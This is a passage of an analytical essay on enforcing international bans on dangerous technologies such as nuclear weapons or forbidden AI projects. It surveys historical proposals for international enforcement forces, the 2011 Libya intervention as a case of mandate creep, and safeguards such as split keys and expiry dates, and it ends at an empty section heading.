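If the target has nuclear weapons, the larger war could be a catastrophe. Suppose it would be as bad as the disaster the enforcer wants to prevent. With the figures used above, a strike after one alarm is then justified only if the chance that it starts a nuclear war is below 1.8%. If the evidence is certain, the limit rises to 10%. A strike would therefore require excellent evidence and a small risk of war, and nobody can estimate that risk to within a few percentage points.

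A supporter of striking could answer that some disasters are worse than nuclear war. If the forbidden project might kill all eight billion people and the war 800 million, the limits rise tenfold, to 18% and 100%. But these limits still depend on q and r, which for a new technology are little better than guesses.

Countries have attacked nuclear-armed states without provoking a nuclear response. In May 2025 India bombed what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and the two countries attacked each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire after four days. The next month Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian long-range bombers, including models that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia replied with conventional missiles and drones. These cases offer only modest reassurance about a strike on a leading AI project, because a government might consider such a project vital to its future, and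 neither case involved an attempt to take away something that important.

The risk of a larger war depends as much on what the target fears losing as on what it loses. Schelling (1960) argues in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that the main remedy for hasty decisions is a nuclear force that can survive an attack. A government that knows it can still retaliate later has time to find out what is happening, and its opponent, knowing this, can be calmer too. An enforcer that bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would therefore be safer if the country's missiles and submarines were secure and the bombs fell far from them. If the raid also disabled the country's radars, its government might think it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent.

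### Containing the fighting

**Limits on targets** probably do the most to prevent a larger war. India announced in May 2025 that its first strikes were measured and had avoided Pakistani military facilities. This may have helped to keep the war short, though the fighting spread beyond those first targets. Iran stopped fighting after twelve days in 2025, when its leadership had survived, but fought on in 2026 after its leader was killed. Restraint is difficult when a site is buried or well defended. Israel had to suppress Iran's air defences before anyone could reach Fordow, and such a campaign looks much like an invasion when it begins.

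**Warnings** let people leave a building and show that the attack has a narrow aim. The best recent example is Iran's notice before it hit Al Udeid, which worked because Iran wanted to be seen retaliating and did not need to destroy any particular target. An enforcer trying to seize or destroy movable equipment would lose much of it by giving a day's notice. Telling the target what the attacker means to leave alone would still help a little, even once the bombs are falling.

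**Hotlines** are inexpensive and worth having, but they help only if the other side answers. During the Sino-Soviet border fighting of March 1969, the Soviet premier Kosygin tried to telephone Mao, and the Chinese operator refused to connect him. In May 2025 Indian and Pakistani commanders agreed their ceasefire over an existing military line. A hotline doesn't give the other side a reason to believe the caller, since a government planning a much bigger attack would also say that its raid was limited. Schelling suggested keeping observers on standby so that a country could invite them in during a crisis to confirm that it was not preparing to strike. He also wanted both sides to plan beforehand how to stand down together, because whichever side relaxes first is briefly vulnerable.

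**Declared thresholds** let a government know what will bring an attack, so that it can avoid one. Deterring a government is also easier than making it stop, since, as Schelling points out, a deterrent threat leaves the first move to the other side, while an enforcer trying to compel usually has to start doing harm before its threat is believed. But a threshold deters only if the enforcer would notice somebody crossing it, and declaring one puts the enforcer's reputation at stake. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line, and his critics still cite his decision not to bomb in 2013, even though the deal with Russia removed Syria's declared stockpile. An enforcer afraid of such criticism may attack on evidence it would otherwise think too weak.

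## Postwar designs for an international enforcement force

In every attack on a nuclear programme described so far, one government or a pair of allies judged the evidence, chose the target and decided how much risk of war to accept. For more than a century, people have designed international forces that could do this instead. The most detailed designs date from the twenty years after 1945.

### Forces for the League of Nations

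In 1919, while governments were drafting the Covenant of the League of Nations, the former French prime minister Léon Bourgeois proposed giving the League an international army. His second choice was national contingents under a permanent staff, which would also check that members kept their disarmament promises. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, recount that President Wilson thought Americans would never accept foreign inspection of their armed forces. Lord Robert Cecil, representing Britain, agreed, and the proposal failed.

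France tried again at the Disarmament Conference of 1932. Its war minister, André Tardieu, proposed that governments set aside their major weapons for use only on the League's orders, and that the League have its own police force. The Welsh politician David Davies, later Lord Davies, had proposed a bolder version in *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930). National armies would keep roughly the weapons of 1914, and only an international police force would have newer and stronger ones, such as bombers and tanks.

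Under Davies's plan, the international police would probably have had enough time to stop a violation. A government that wanted to defy them would have needed years to build a modern air force from nothing, while the police could have sent bombers within days. The weak point was civil aviation, because a government could have turned airliners into makeshift bombers fairly quickly. The great powers would also have had to hand over their best weapons before the plan could begin.

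The League did assemble one force, of about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers. They arrived in December 1934 in the Saar, a coal-mining district under League administration, to keep order while its people voted on rejoining Germany. They never had to use their weapons, but Germany had accepted the force and expected to win, which it did with about 90% of the vote. Stopping the German army was not part of the soldiers' task, and they could not have done it.

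### Plants spread among nations

In March 1946 the US government published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for controlling atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, led its consultants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied many of the ideas. The consultants did not trust inspection alone, because if governments could legally own enrichment plants, an inspector would have to prove that a government meant to misuse its plant.

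One postwar plan proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. A government or company that mined uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, whatever it wanted the uranium for. This would remove much of the work of confirming a violation, because inspectors would have to find the mine but not prove a motive.

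The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. A government could seize the ones on its territory, but it would have to throw out the Authority's staff, which everybody would notice, and it would still have to make the bombs. The wartime American project took just under ten months from starting its first large plutonium reactor to testing a bomb, so other governments might have most of a year to respond. They would also have plants on their own territory.

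This is still one of the best designs for detecting violations quickly. But the warning would have been much shorter if the seized plants held bomb-grade metal, which the IAEA estimates takes only 7–10 days to shape into bomb parts. The consultants put some hope in denaturing, or mixing bomb material with other isotopes to spoil it. This works for uranium, though anyone with an enrichment plant can reverse it. With plutonium, it only makes the material harder to use.

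The plan left governments to respond to violations. If one state seized its plants, the others could seize theirs and build bombs too, or they could go to war. Building bombs would have been a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, and it would have ended the prohibition. Private groups would have found it very hard to get uranium, and a large state could not have cheated at a known plant without warning everybody. But the plan gave nobody any new means of stopping such a state.

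### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch thought the plan lacked penalties. In June 1946 he told the commission that people wanted "an international law with teeth in it". He proposed swift and certain punishment for anyone who had a bomb, separated material for one, seized a plant or obstructed the Authority. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls and punishments were in place.

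Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. Governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. He refused to give up the veto and objected that an Authority with such wide powers would interfere in the Soviet economy. His government also had reason to fear majority votes. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

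Removing the veto would have shortened only the time needed to authorise enforcement. Neither the Authority nor the UN had an army to send, and punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a world war whether or not it had a veto. Acheson later wrote that the talk of punishment added nothing to the treaty and made Soviet acceptance almost impossible. His criticism is convincing for the great powers, but the veto matters more when the violator is a smaller state protected by a permanent member.

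### The forces promised in the Charter

The Security Council was supposed to have forces of its own to call on. In Article 43 of the UN Charter, members promise to make troops, bases and rights of passage available to the Council under special agreements. The Charter also set up a Military Staff Committee, in which the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members (or their representatives) would plan how to use these forces. The committee reported on the principles in April 1947, when its members had agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles.

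The Council then asked how large the whole force should be. China broadly accepted the British figures, and the other four gave these estimates.

| Estimate by | Army divisions | Aircraft | Of which bombers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 3,800 | 1,250 | 6 |
| France | 16 | 1,275 | 775 | 6 |
| Britain | 8–12 | 1,200 | 600 | 4 |
| Soviet Union | 12 | 1,200 | 600 | none |

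Lopez-Claros and colleagues quote Brian Urquhart, a former senior UN official, who describes the American figures as what the United States would have supplied, but the committee's estimates were for the whole force.

Twenty divisions meant more than 300,000 troops. *Peace*, a guide for discussion groups (Van Slyck, 1963), reports that the United States mobilised 300,000 combat troops and 180 ships in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The American planners of 1947 therefore wanted a force about large enough for one confrontation of that kind. The force in the Soviet estimate would have been enough against a weak or middling state, but it had no carriers and would have needed a friendly airfield near the target.

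The members differed more sharply over what each would contribute. The Soviet Union wanted the five to supply equal forces of the same composition, with exceptions only if the Council approved them. The other four wanted contributions that were comparable overall, so that one country might send ships and another infantry. Strict equality would have limited every member to what the weakest could supply, so if China had no carriers to offer, the others could not have supplied any either.

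The Soviet Union also wanted each contingent to be stationed in its own country and to return there within 30 to 90 days of finishing an operation. The Americans and British had bases around the world and wanted the force to be able to use them. Soviet officials feared, with some reason, that this would give UN approval to Western garrisons abroad. But a force that has to start from home each time takes longer to arrive. In 1990 the American-led coalition needed more than five months to gather its army against Iraq, even though it could use Saudi ports and airfields.

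The committee told the Council in 1948 that it could not make progress. No government has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

Even with a complete set of agreements, the force would have been of little use against two of the four kinds of violator. Local police would deal with a private group in a cooperative state, and the veto protected every permanent member, including the first four states to build nuclear weapons. Some later nuclear powers, such as India and North Korea, have no veto, but attacking them would have risked a nuclear reply. The force might have been useful against a group in a weak state, or against a state without nuclear weapons or a great-power protector.

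The force would also have consisted of troops on loan. Time's *Freedom from Attack*, an article on international policing, calls the strength of any confederation "entirely borrowed" from its members, who can demand it back at any time. Relying on borrowed troops was a problem for the UN in May 1994, when the Security Council decided to enlarge its mission in Rwanda during the genocide. Nineteen governments had promised to keep troops on standby for the UN, but according to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, none agreed to send any. The Secretary-General later asked 60 governments for soldiers to protect Rwandan refugees in Zaire and got none.

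Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, tried to avoid the problem by recruiting individuals. In 1948 he proposed a UN Guard of up to 5,000 to supervise truces and plebiscites. The Soviet Union objected strongly, and the United States, Britain and France thought the Guard too large, so Lie cut it to 800. He later suggested a legion of volunteers, but his successor withdrew the idea. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the Council could authorise a defence only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, and the United States led the defending force.

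### Clark and Sohn's Peace Force

In 1944 the US Secretary of War told Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer who had been advising him, to go home and find a way to prevent all future wars. Clark wrote *World Peace through World Law* (1958) with Louis Sohn, who also designed the disarmament tribunals described earlier. The book redrafts the UN Charter article by article and is the most thorough published plan for an enforcement force.

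*The Clark-Sohn Plan*, by Baratta, describes a scheme in which every state would give up its armed forces, apart from police, over ten years, leaving only the UN with an army. The peoples of the world would elect the General Assembly, which would have the main responsibility for peace, and nobody would have a veto. World courts could try individuals, including heads of government. Baratta expects the UN to need force no more often than a democratic state does at home, since it could usually arrest the people responsible instead of attacking their country.

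The UN Peace Force would have 200,000 to 600,000 full-time volunteers and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million who would train part-time and live at home. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), an otherwise scornful article, lists the precautions. No more than 3% of the force could come from any one country. Citizens of the twelve most populous states could not serve in the top command, and those states could not host bases. The main bases would be on easily defended islands and peninsulas, and Sohn suggested places such as Iceland, Malta, Cyprus, Trinidad and Ceylon.

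With each country capped at 3% of the force, soldiers would have to come from at least 34 countries. The twelve largest states, which then had about two-thirds of the world's people, could provide at most 36% of them. If the force had to act against one of these states, few of its members would be fighting their own country. However, the engineers, pilots and staff officers a modern force needs were concentrated in those states. According to the 1965 article, Clark and Sohn offer no evidence that such a rearrangement of military strength would work.

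The choice of bases adds to the response time. Trinidad is more than 4,000 km from Chicago, which bombers could cover in hours, but an armoured division with its fuel and ammunition would need weeks. Once the world had disarmed, that delay might be acceptable, because the target state would have no army ready and would need months to raise one. The plan would therefore work fairly well against a state without nuclear weapons or an armed group in a weak state, provided that disarmament had actually happened.

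### Weapons hidden before inspection began

In a talk at Harvard in the mid-1950s, Sohn called for a UN police force with enough atomic weapons to counterbalance any that the big powers might hide from inspectors. His reason, as quoted in the Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn*, was that "you can control future production of weapons" but "you can't inspect the past."

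By 1962 the United States had about 25,000 nuclear warheads. Even if inspectors could check its production records to within 1%, an excellent result, up to 250 warheads could be missing without anyone being able to prove it. A bomb is small enough to hide in a garage and gives little sign of its presence.

An enforcement force may be able to stop a secret factory before it produces a bomb, but a bomb built before the ban and then hidden leaves no breakout time in which to act. If the force cannot find the bomb, it can only threaten to punish its use. Clark and Sohn's plan would not normally give the Peace Force nuclear weapons. A separate UN nuclear authority would keep some, and the Assembly could release them if a state used such weapons or was about to. This makes an accident or a mutiny less dangerous, but it slows the response when speed matters most, because the Assembly must vote and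 the weapons must then be delivered.

Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist and former State Department official, was more willing to arm the force. In 1962 he wrote *A World Effectively Controlled by the United Nations*, a study commissioned by the US government. He thought control meant a supranational body with compulsory membership and more power than any state. He imagined a force of about 500,000 people, recruited individually, with 50 to 100 nuclear missiles on mobile launchers and submarines. Each warhead would yield about a megaton, equal to a million tons of TNT.

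Those missiles could survive a surprise attack, so the force should be calmer in a crisis, for the reason Schelling gave. But a large state could have hidden 250 warheads, which might outnumber the missiles, and the UN would then be another nuclear power facing a nuclear-armed violator. The UN would not need to match that number to deter an attack, since a few dozen megaton weapons could wreck any country. It would, however, need a governing body willing to order their use, and the hidden weapons might give the state enough confidence to defy the UN over something less serious than an attack.

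Bloomfield doubted that states would accept such an authority unless a grave crisis or a war frightened them into it. His study was nevertheless close to stated U.S. policy. His *Foreword* to a collection of essays published the next year traces that policy to Secretary of State Christian Herter, who announced in 1960 that general disarmament would require an international force too strong for any state to challenge. Bloomfield calls this limited world government under another name and suspects that its sponsors did not fully understand what it implied.

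The Soviet Union accepted part of the idea. In September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin agreed on principles for complete disarmament, including a UN peace force and inspectors not subject to a veto. The result was a short joint statement, though Baratta describes it as a complete plan, and it left Sohn's problem unresolved. McCloy wanted inspectors to verify the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, which Zorin called espionage. Without that verification, inspectors could confirm that a thousand missiles had been destroyed but not know how many remained.

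### The debate of 1963

*International Force* (Bloomfield, 1963) was a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Several of the writers Bloomfield recruited, including Schelling, had thought hard about strategy or soldiers but not about UN forces.

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling warned readers not to expect an ideal strategy, since the United States and the Soviet Union had trouble enough finding their own. But unless the force was only for show, it would have to decide which dangers to prepare for and how to meet them, and governments would fight over that decision because so much depended on it. If a large industrial state in a disarmed world expelled the inspectors and began to rearm, the force could occupy the country, bomb its factories, threaten it, or already have troops holding key places there.

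**Occupation** would give the force the most complete control, but it takes a very large number of people. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, found in 1995 that difficult occupations had needed about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, occupying the Soviet Union of 1963, with some 220 million people, would have taken 4.4 million. Clark and Sohn's force would have had 1.8 million at its largest, with every reservist called up. That might be enough to occupy a country of 90 million, if the force were not needed anywhere else.

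**Bombing** is much faster. In the early 1960s enrichment plants were huge and few, and a force with good intelligence could have wrecked them within a day of receiving its orders. The strikes would have delayed a new bomb, though each further round would have gained less time. Bombing could have done less to stop ordinary rearmament, because a large country has thousands of workshops that can make rifles or vehicles.

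Threats take little effort while they work, but a government that rearms in small steps never does anything terrible enough to make a megaton warhead a believable response. If its rulers doubt that an international council would kill a million people over a reopened tank factory, they will keep rearming, and the council must either carry out the threat or give way. A threat to destroy only the factory is easier to believe, but the force then needs accurate bombers as well as missiles.

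The 1965 article credits Schelling with proposing that the force **hold places in advance** by stationing itself inside the big industrial countries, and calls this far more practical than Sohn's islands. Garrisons of 2,000 at each of 100 important sites would take 200,000 troops, the minimum size of Clark and Sohn's standing force. They could act at those sites almost immediately. A state that wanted to take the sites would have to attack UN soldiers, which would be as clear a signal as seizing the Authority's plants under the 1946 plan. But the garrisons would be small and surrounded. If the host country turned on them, they would become hostages, and it could capture any nuclear weapons they guarded.

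Of these strategies, advance garrisons best satisfy the time condition, at least at known sites. They are also the hardest for a great power to accept, because they would permanently place a foreign army next to its most valuable factories.

Schelling also noted in a footnote that NATO allies could not openly plan for certain dangers, because the plans would offend one of them. An international force would have this trouble with almost every plan it made. Its staff would include officers from the states it might have to fight, and a leaked plan for occupying one of those states could break up the organisation. If the planners avoided the subject, the force would lose weeks in an emergency working out what to do.

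Hans Morgenthau, an American writer on power politics, argued that any police force must be reliable and effective. A reliable force is loyal to the political authority and shares its view of law and justice. How effective it is depends on its strength relative to the people likely to break the law. A city's police can be effective because lawbreakers are usually few and unorganised, but the lawbreakers an international force faces may be whole states. In 1963 the United States alone produced more than a quarter of the world's output, and disarmament would not have removed its ability to rearm.

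His first test is just as hard to pass, because soldiers from 34 or more countries would have to agree to attack a state that some of their own governments supported. The 3% quota does not prevent blocs, since fifteen allied states could supply 45% of the force. The 1965 article similarly argues from military history that armies usually draw their morale from a nation. Supporters often cited the French Foreign Legion as a successful army of foreigners, but the article answers that the Legion has French officers and discipline, obeys a French government, and has always had trouble with desertion.

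Morgenthau believed that a dependable international police would first need a world community that shared ideas of justice. Some defenders of world government thought this standard too high. They argued that a new institution needs only enough people willing to support it, and polls in Western countries found support ranging from a large minority to a clear majority. The polls are weak evidence, because people can easily favour a world government that has never sent troops to their own country. Still, Morgenthau's test is too strict for a force with one limited job. Governments that disagree about justice may still agree that nobody should build a particular weapon, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council did for a while over Iraq after 1991.

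The Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann called his essay "Erewhon or Lilliput?", after Samuel Butler's imaginary country and Jonathan Swift's land of tiny people. Both names fit the whole series of designs. A force could defeat the great powers only in an imaginary world where they had already disarmed and submitted to it. In practice they would tolerate only tiny forces, and even Lie's 5,000 guards had been too many.

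Both men's objections apply most strongly to a nuclear-armed violator and much less to an armed group in a weak state, where a few thousand reliable soldiers might be enough. The planners of general disarmament had given such cases little attention because they were thinking about a war between two superpowers. Meanwhile, the UN improvised a force and sent it to the Congo in 1960. It helped to hold the country together, but Bloomfield's *Foreword* notes that the operation brought the organisation to the verge of bankruptcy.

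### What the UN can field now

The UN still has no army. Governments lend it soldiers for particular missions and can withdraw them, and the contingents also answer to commanders at home, who want to avoid casualties. In October 2025 officials said they would have to send home about a quarter of the UN's troops and police, some 13,000 to 14,000 people, because member states had not paid their contributions. That would leave around 40,000, spread across missions on several continents. The only armed or police unit the UN keeps permanently ready is a few dozen police advisers based in Italy. Governments also register units they might send at short notice, but they can refuse when asked, as they did in 1994.

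Some people still propose a larger force. Lopez-Claros and colleagues want a standing force of 600,000 to 1.2 million, modelled on Clark and Sohn's, and estimate that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year, or roughly $190,000 each. The United States was then spending around $500,000 for each of its active troops, so the estimate looks low for a force that might have to defeat a modern army or destroy a buried plant.

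*Global Peace Enforcement*, by Benjamin, Harris and Leadbetter, proposed a more modest start, asking the UN to study what permanent forces would require. In the meantime, it proposed opening NATO, or a successor, to every democracy willing to contribute money or troops, which would provide bombers and trained staff much sooner. In a reply printed with the paper, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime bomb project on grounds of conscience, objected that such a body would divide the world, threaten the states it excluded and weaken the UN.

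Today's UN peacekeepers could guard a laboratory or a stock of seized material if the host government invited them and no strong force tried to retake it. They have no bombers and no means of fighting their way to a defended site. If the Security Council decided to stop a government's forbidden project by force, it would have to ask member states to do it, and only a handful could.

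## Whether the power to strike can be kept narrow

Suppose governments did build a force that could fight its way to any defended site. They would presumably give it a narrow mandate, meaning authority to use force only to stop one defined class of activity, such as making nuclear weapons or training forbidden AI models. But a force strong enough to carry out that mandate everywhere could do a great deal else. The reasoning runs like this:

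1. A ban that allows no violations has to hold against every state, including the strongest.
2. A violator will put its project in the best-protected place it has, so the force must be able to find that place and get through its defences.
3. The same defences protect the country's ports, power stations and ministries, so a force that can get through them can threaten those too.
4. A government that cannot protect such things will have to listen when the force's commanders make demands about trade, borders or who should govern.
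5. Weaker states could resist even less.

This can be called the general-instrument argument, because the force could coerce anyone about anything. The mandate limits what its commanders may do, but nobody could stop them if they ignored it. Bloomfield saw part of the problem in 1963. His *Foreword* lists the force's command and location among the "possibly decisive issues", since one nation might seize control of it.

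The force's intelligence could be used just as easily for other purposes. Agents and sensors good enough to find any hidden laboratory could also find exiles or a rival's submarines. American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq, on a small scale, for spying beyond their purpose.

### Where the argument weakens

Enforcement could be limited to a force capable of stopping only armed groups and weak states. Such a force would not threaten the great powers, though its likely targets would still have reason to fear it. But it would exempt the states most able to build the forbidden technology.

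Disarmament would allow an international force to be smaller, but it would not make the force's power narrower. If every national army shrank by 90%, the force could shrink by 90% too and keep the same relative advantage over the strongest state. Clark and Sohn's Peace Force would have had this advantage over every disarmed country, although it would have cost less than a force built to beat modern armies, and a country might have rearmed against it in a year or two.

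Inspectors and guards do not need to be able to fight their way into a site if the host state cooperates. A force that depends on consent cannot easily dictate to its hosts, but it fails when a host withdraws consent, which a government planning a serious violation is likely to do.

The power to destroy things in a country is also different from the power to command its government. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 before the Yugoslav government gave up control of one province, Kosovo. Iran has not surrendered after nine months of war against much stronger enemies. The political scientist Robert Pape concluded in 1996 that bombing cities had rarely made governments give way. An international force with bombers but no large army would therefore be a poor tool for ruling the world, although governments might still give in to it over smaller matters.

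The most promising exception is a tool that works on only one kind of equipment. A remote switch built into centrifuges could stop enrichment and little else. A shut-off for AI chips would be less narrow, because hospitals and banks use the same chips. It would become a more general weapon as more of the economy came to run on them. Neither switch would work on machines a government builds for itself, so an enforcer that relied on them might still want bombers in reserve.

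The general-instrument argument is therefore strong for a force meant to stop a hostile great power and much weaker for the other jobs. It addresses only what a force could do, not whether people would stretch a narrow mandate in practice. Libya is the best recent case for examining that second question.

### Libya in 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi, and by mid-March his troops were closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi. On 17 March the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution, reproduced with a record of the debate in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya, Authorizing ‘All Necessary Measures’* (2011), allowed member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, but ruled out a foreign occupation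 force of any form. States had to report their actions to the Secretary-General, who would report to the Council every month. The permission to use force had no end date.

The French foreign minister told the Council that "perhaps only a matter of hours" remained, and the meeting lasted 55 minutes. Russia's ambassador complained that nobody had said who would enforce the resolution or what limits the engagement would have. Brazil thought the text went beyond the no-fly zone that the Arab League had asked for.

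French, British and American forces began bombing on 19 March, and NATO soon took command. Gaddafi's troops did not take Benghazi. On 28 March President Obama said that widening the military mission to include regime change "would be a mistake", but he later seemed to change his mind (Common Dreams, 2011). On 15 April Cameron, Obama and Sarkozy wrote in *Joint article on Libya* that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force. But they also wrote that NATO had to continue operating "so long as Qadhafi is in power" and that he must "go for good". NATO aircraft flew about 9,700 strike missions over seven months. In October they hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing, and rebels caught and killed him.

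General David Richards, who headed the British armed forces at the time, described the change in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). His plan had included a pause after the rescue of Benghazi so that politicians could try to negotiate. Britain's allies did not accept the pause, and it got little support in London. More and more people argued that civilians would be safe only if Gaddafi left power, and protecting them "morphed almost ineluctably" into removing him. By April, he said, everyone was focused on regime change.

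The committee concluded in September 2016 that the mission had drifted. It found that the British government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated (Euronews, 2016). The committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, blamed frightening intelligence and the memory of Srebrenica, where the world had not prevented a massacre in 1995.

The government replied that November that its action had "undoubtedly" saved lives and that Gaddafi had had the means and motivation to carry out his threats, according to the Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign*. IBTimes UK's *UK intervention in Libya 'saved lives and weakened Isis' says government response* reports that it defended the later attacks on military sites by noting that the regime had failed to implement a ceasefire. The government also said its objective had "remained clear at all times" and that it had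 turned to regime change only in June. Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016) contrasts the June date with what Cameron had written in April, and Richards's testimony also contradicts that date.

The rest of the defence is stronger. If a ruler is the source of the danger, stopping his tanks outside one city protects people only until he sends them somewhere else. An enforcer of a technology ban would face the same temptation to remove the government. It can bomb a plant, but the government that built the plant may build another, and Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without regime change. A mandate to use "all necessary measures" also lets the people doing the bombing decide what is necessary. The mandate can therefore widen even if nobody plots to widen it or seizes control of the force.

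The power to strike does not always widen. In 1991 the American-led coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, although the UN resolution also authorized it to restore peace in the area and Baghdad was within reach. The coalition's leaders did not want to occupy Iraq, and their Arab partners had joined only to free Kuwait.

An enforcer that stretches one mandate is likely to have more trouble getting the next. South Africa voted for Resolution 1973 on Libya, but by June 2011 its president was complaining that NATO was abusing it to pursue regime change. In October, Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya. A commentary in Middle East Eye argues that the Libyan intervention undermined a rare moment of great-power unity on the use of force. Russia also had an ally to protect in Syria, so it might have vetoed the resolution anyway.

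### Six safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| National quotas and scattered bases | one country taking over the force | cohesion, and time to assemble |
| Several keys for one action | a commander acting alone | some justified strikes |
| Courts and published evidence | attacks based on errors or pretexts | days to months, and some secret sources |
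| Expiry dates | use of an old permission for a new purpose | persistence, since the target can wait |
| Too few troops to hold territory | occupation | control of whatever the force finds |
| States that keep enough arms to resist | the force ruling everyone | strength against armed violators |

In a statement quoted by Lopez-Claros and colleagues, Einstein supported a 1932 French plan for an international police force, but wanted its units to mix nationalities, officers included, so that their members would not depend on their own governments. Mixing has a drawback he did not mention there. A government that lends a whole battalion can call it home if the force is misused, but it can't easily recall single volunteers spread over a hundred units. Mixing therefore protects against a takeover by one country but makes a takeover by the force's own generals somewhat easier. Spreading the force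 over ten bases limits what a host can gain by seizing one to a tenth of the force, but it also means that most operations start with only a tenth of the force nearby.

If the keys to a missile or a chip shut-off are split among several people, it can be used only when enough of them agree. Suppose each key-holder has a 20% chance of approving an abusive use and a 90% chance of approving a justified one.

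| Keys required | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 20% | 90% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 59% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 92% |
| Four of five, when three always vote together | 7% | 89% |

Requiring four of the five keys works better than a single key on both counts, but requiring all five blocks 40% of justified actions. The protection depends heavily on the key-holders' independence. If three of them form an alliance, abuse becomes about ten times more likely, as the last row shows. Keys also suit missiles, which can have locks built in, better than they suit infantry brigades.

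Dividing command among people who distrust each other is riskier than dividing keys. Schelling notes in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* that a distrustful authority might appoint generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. Ancient historians say this let the rasher of two consuls lead the army to disaster at Cannae in 216 BC.

A court that must approve each strike could have caught the weak evidence about Al-Shifa, but would be too slow for the shortest deadlines. Judges could instead review urgent strikes afterwards, with personal penalties for commanders who exceeded the mandate. Such a review does much less good if it comes late, as when the British committee reported five years after the bombing of Libya, when Cameron had already left office. The committee also proposed letting officials such as the head of the armed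 forces ask for a written order before doing something against their professional judgement, but the government rejected this. Asking for the order would take minutes and might make a prime minister reconsider.

An expiry date shifts the need to win a vote from those who want to stop using force to those who want to continue. Under Resolution 1973, anyone who wanted to end the bombing of Libya needed a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. If the permission had lasted 90 days, it would have run out on 15 June, two months before Tripoli fell, and Russia or China could have vetoed a renewal. An expiry date can also prevent states from using an old permission for a later purpose. In 2003 Britain and the United States based much of their legal case for invading Iraq on a 1990 resolution about Kuwait. But with a fixed date, Gaddafi could have held on until June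 and then resumed his siege of Misrata. A violator could also hide its equipment until the permission ran out, so an expiry date suits a single raid better than a long campaign.

The Libyan regime fell even though NATO had no army there. Local militias did most of the fighting on the ground, and Richards said the Emiratis and Qataris played a major role in their success. Keeping a force too small to hold territory therefore does little to prevent regime change where somebody else can supply the soldiers. Regime change can also defeat the purpose of the operation. After Gaddafi's fall, weapons from his arsenals went to militias and smugglers, and Richards could not remember Britain doing anything to secure them. If those arsenals had held enriched uranium, removing the government would have made the danger worse.

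Leaving states enough arms to resist works best when they are of similar strength. If ten states each have a strength of 10 and the enforcement force has a strength of 15, the force can defeat any one of them, but any two together can defeat it. A violator then needs only one ally to escape punishment, and a commander who tried to rule all ten could face them all at once. Real states are far less equal. In 2024 the United States spent about as much on its armed forces as the next nine countries combined. By that crude measure, a force able to defeat the United States would also be a match for those nine combined, so most of the world would have to unite to resist it.

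### Deudney's case against a single centre

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is a mistake to start by looking for a safe central force. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that people need protection from two dangers: violence among groups that nobody restrains (anarchy) and violence from a ruler whom nobody can restrain (hierarchy). A world state with a monopoly of force would reduce the first danger by creating the second.

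He calls his alternative negarchy, an order in which the members bind one another and no single centre dominates them. His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to fight one another or run their own foreign policies, but they kept their militias. In 1860 the federal army had about 16,000 soldiers for a population of 31 million, so a president who wanted to rule by force would have needed the militias' help.

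Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made anarchy intolerable for the whole world, as earlier weapons had done for smaller areas, so he isn't defending the present system of independent states. He wants the nuclear powers to restrain themselves jointly, through deep cuts and controls that each can verify. A ban on dangerous AI could follow the same pattern, with American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres.

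A plotter would have to capture several governments at once because there would be no single command to seize, and nobody would need to build a force able to defeat the strongest state. But the same mutual checks can delay a justified action, and they are unlikely to provide the very high reliability that Bostrom thinks the worst technologies require. The powers might also agree to leave one another alone and coerce everybody else. Deudney's example ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, in which the seceding states used the military power they had kept. His supporters can fairly answer that the system lasted over 70 years and that slavery would have strained any union. Even so, members that keep their own forces can use them to resist just decisions as well as tyrannical ones.

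### When machines replace soldiers

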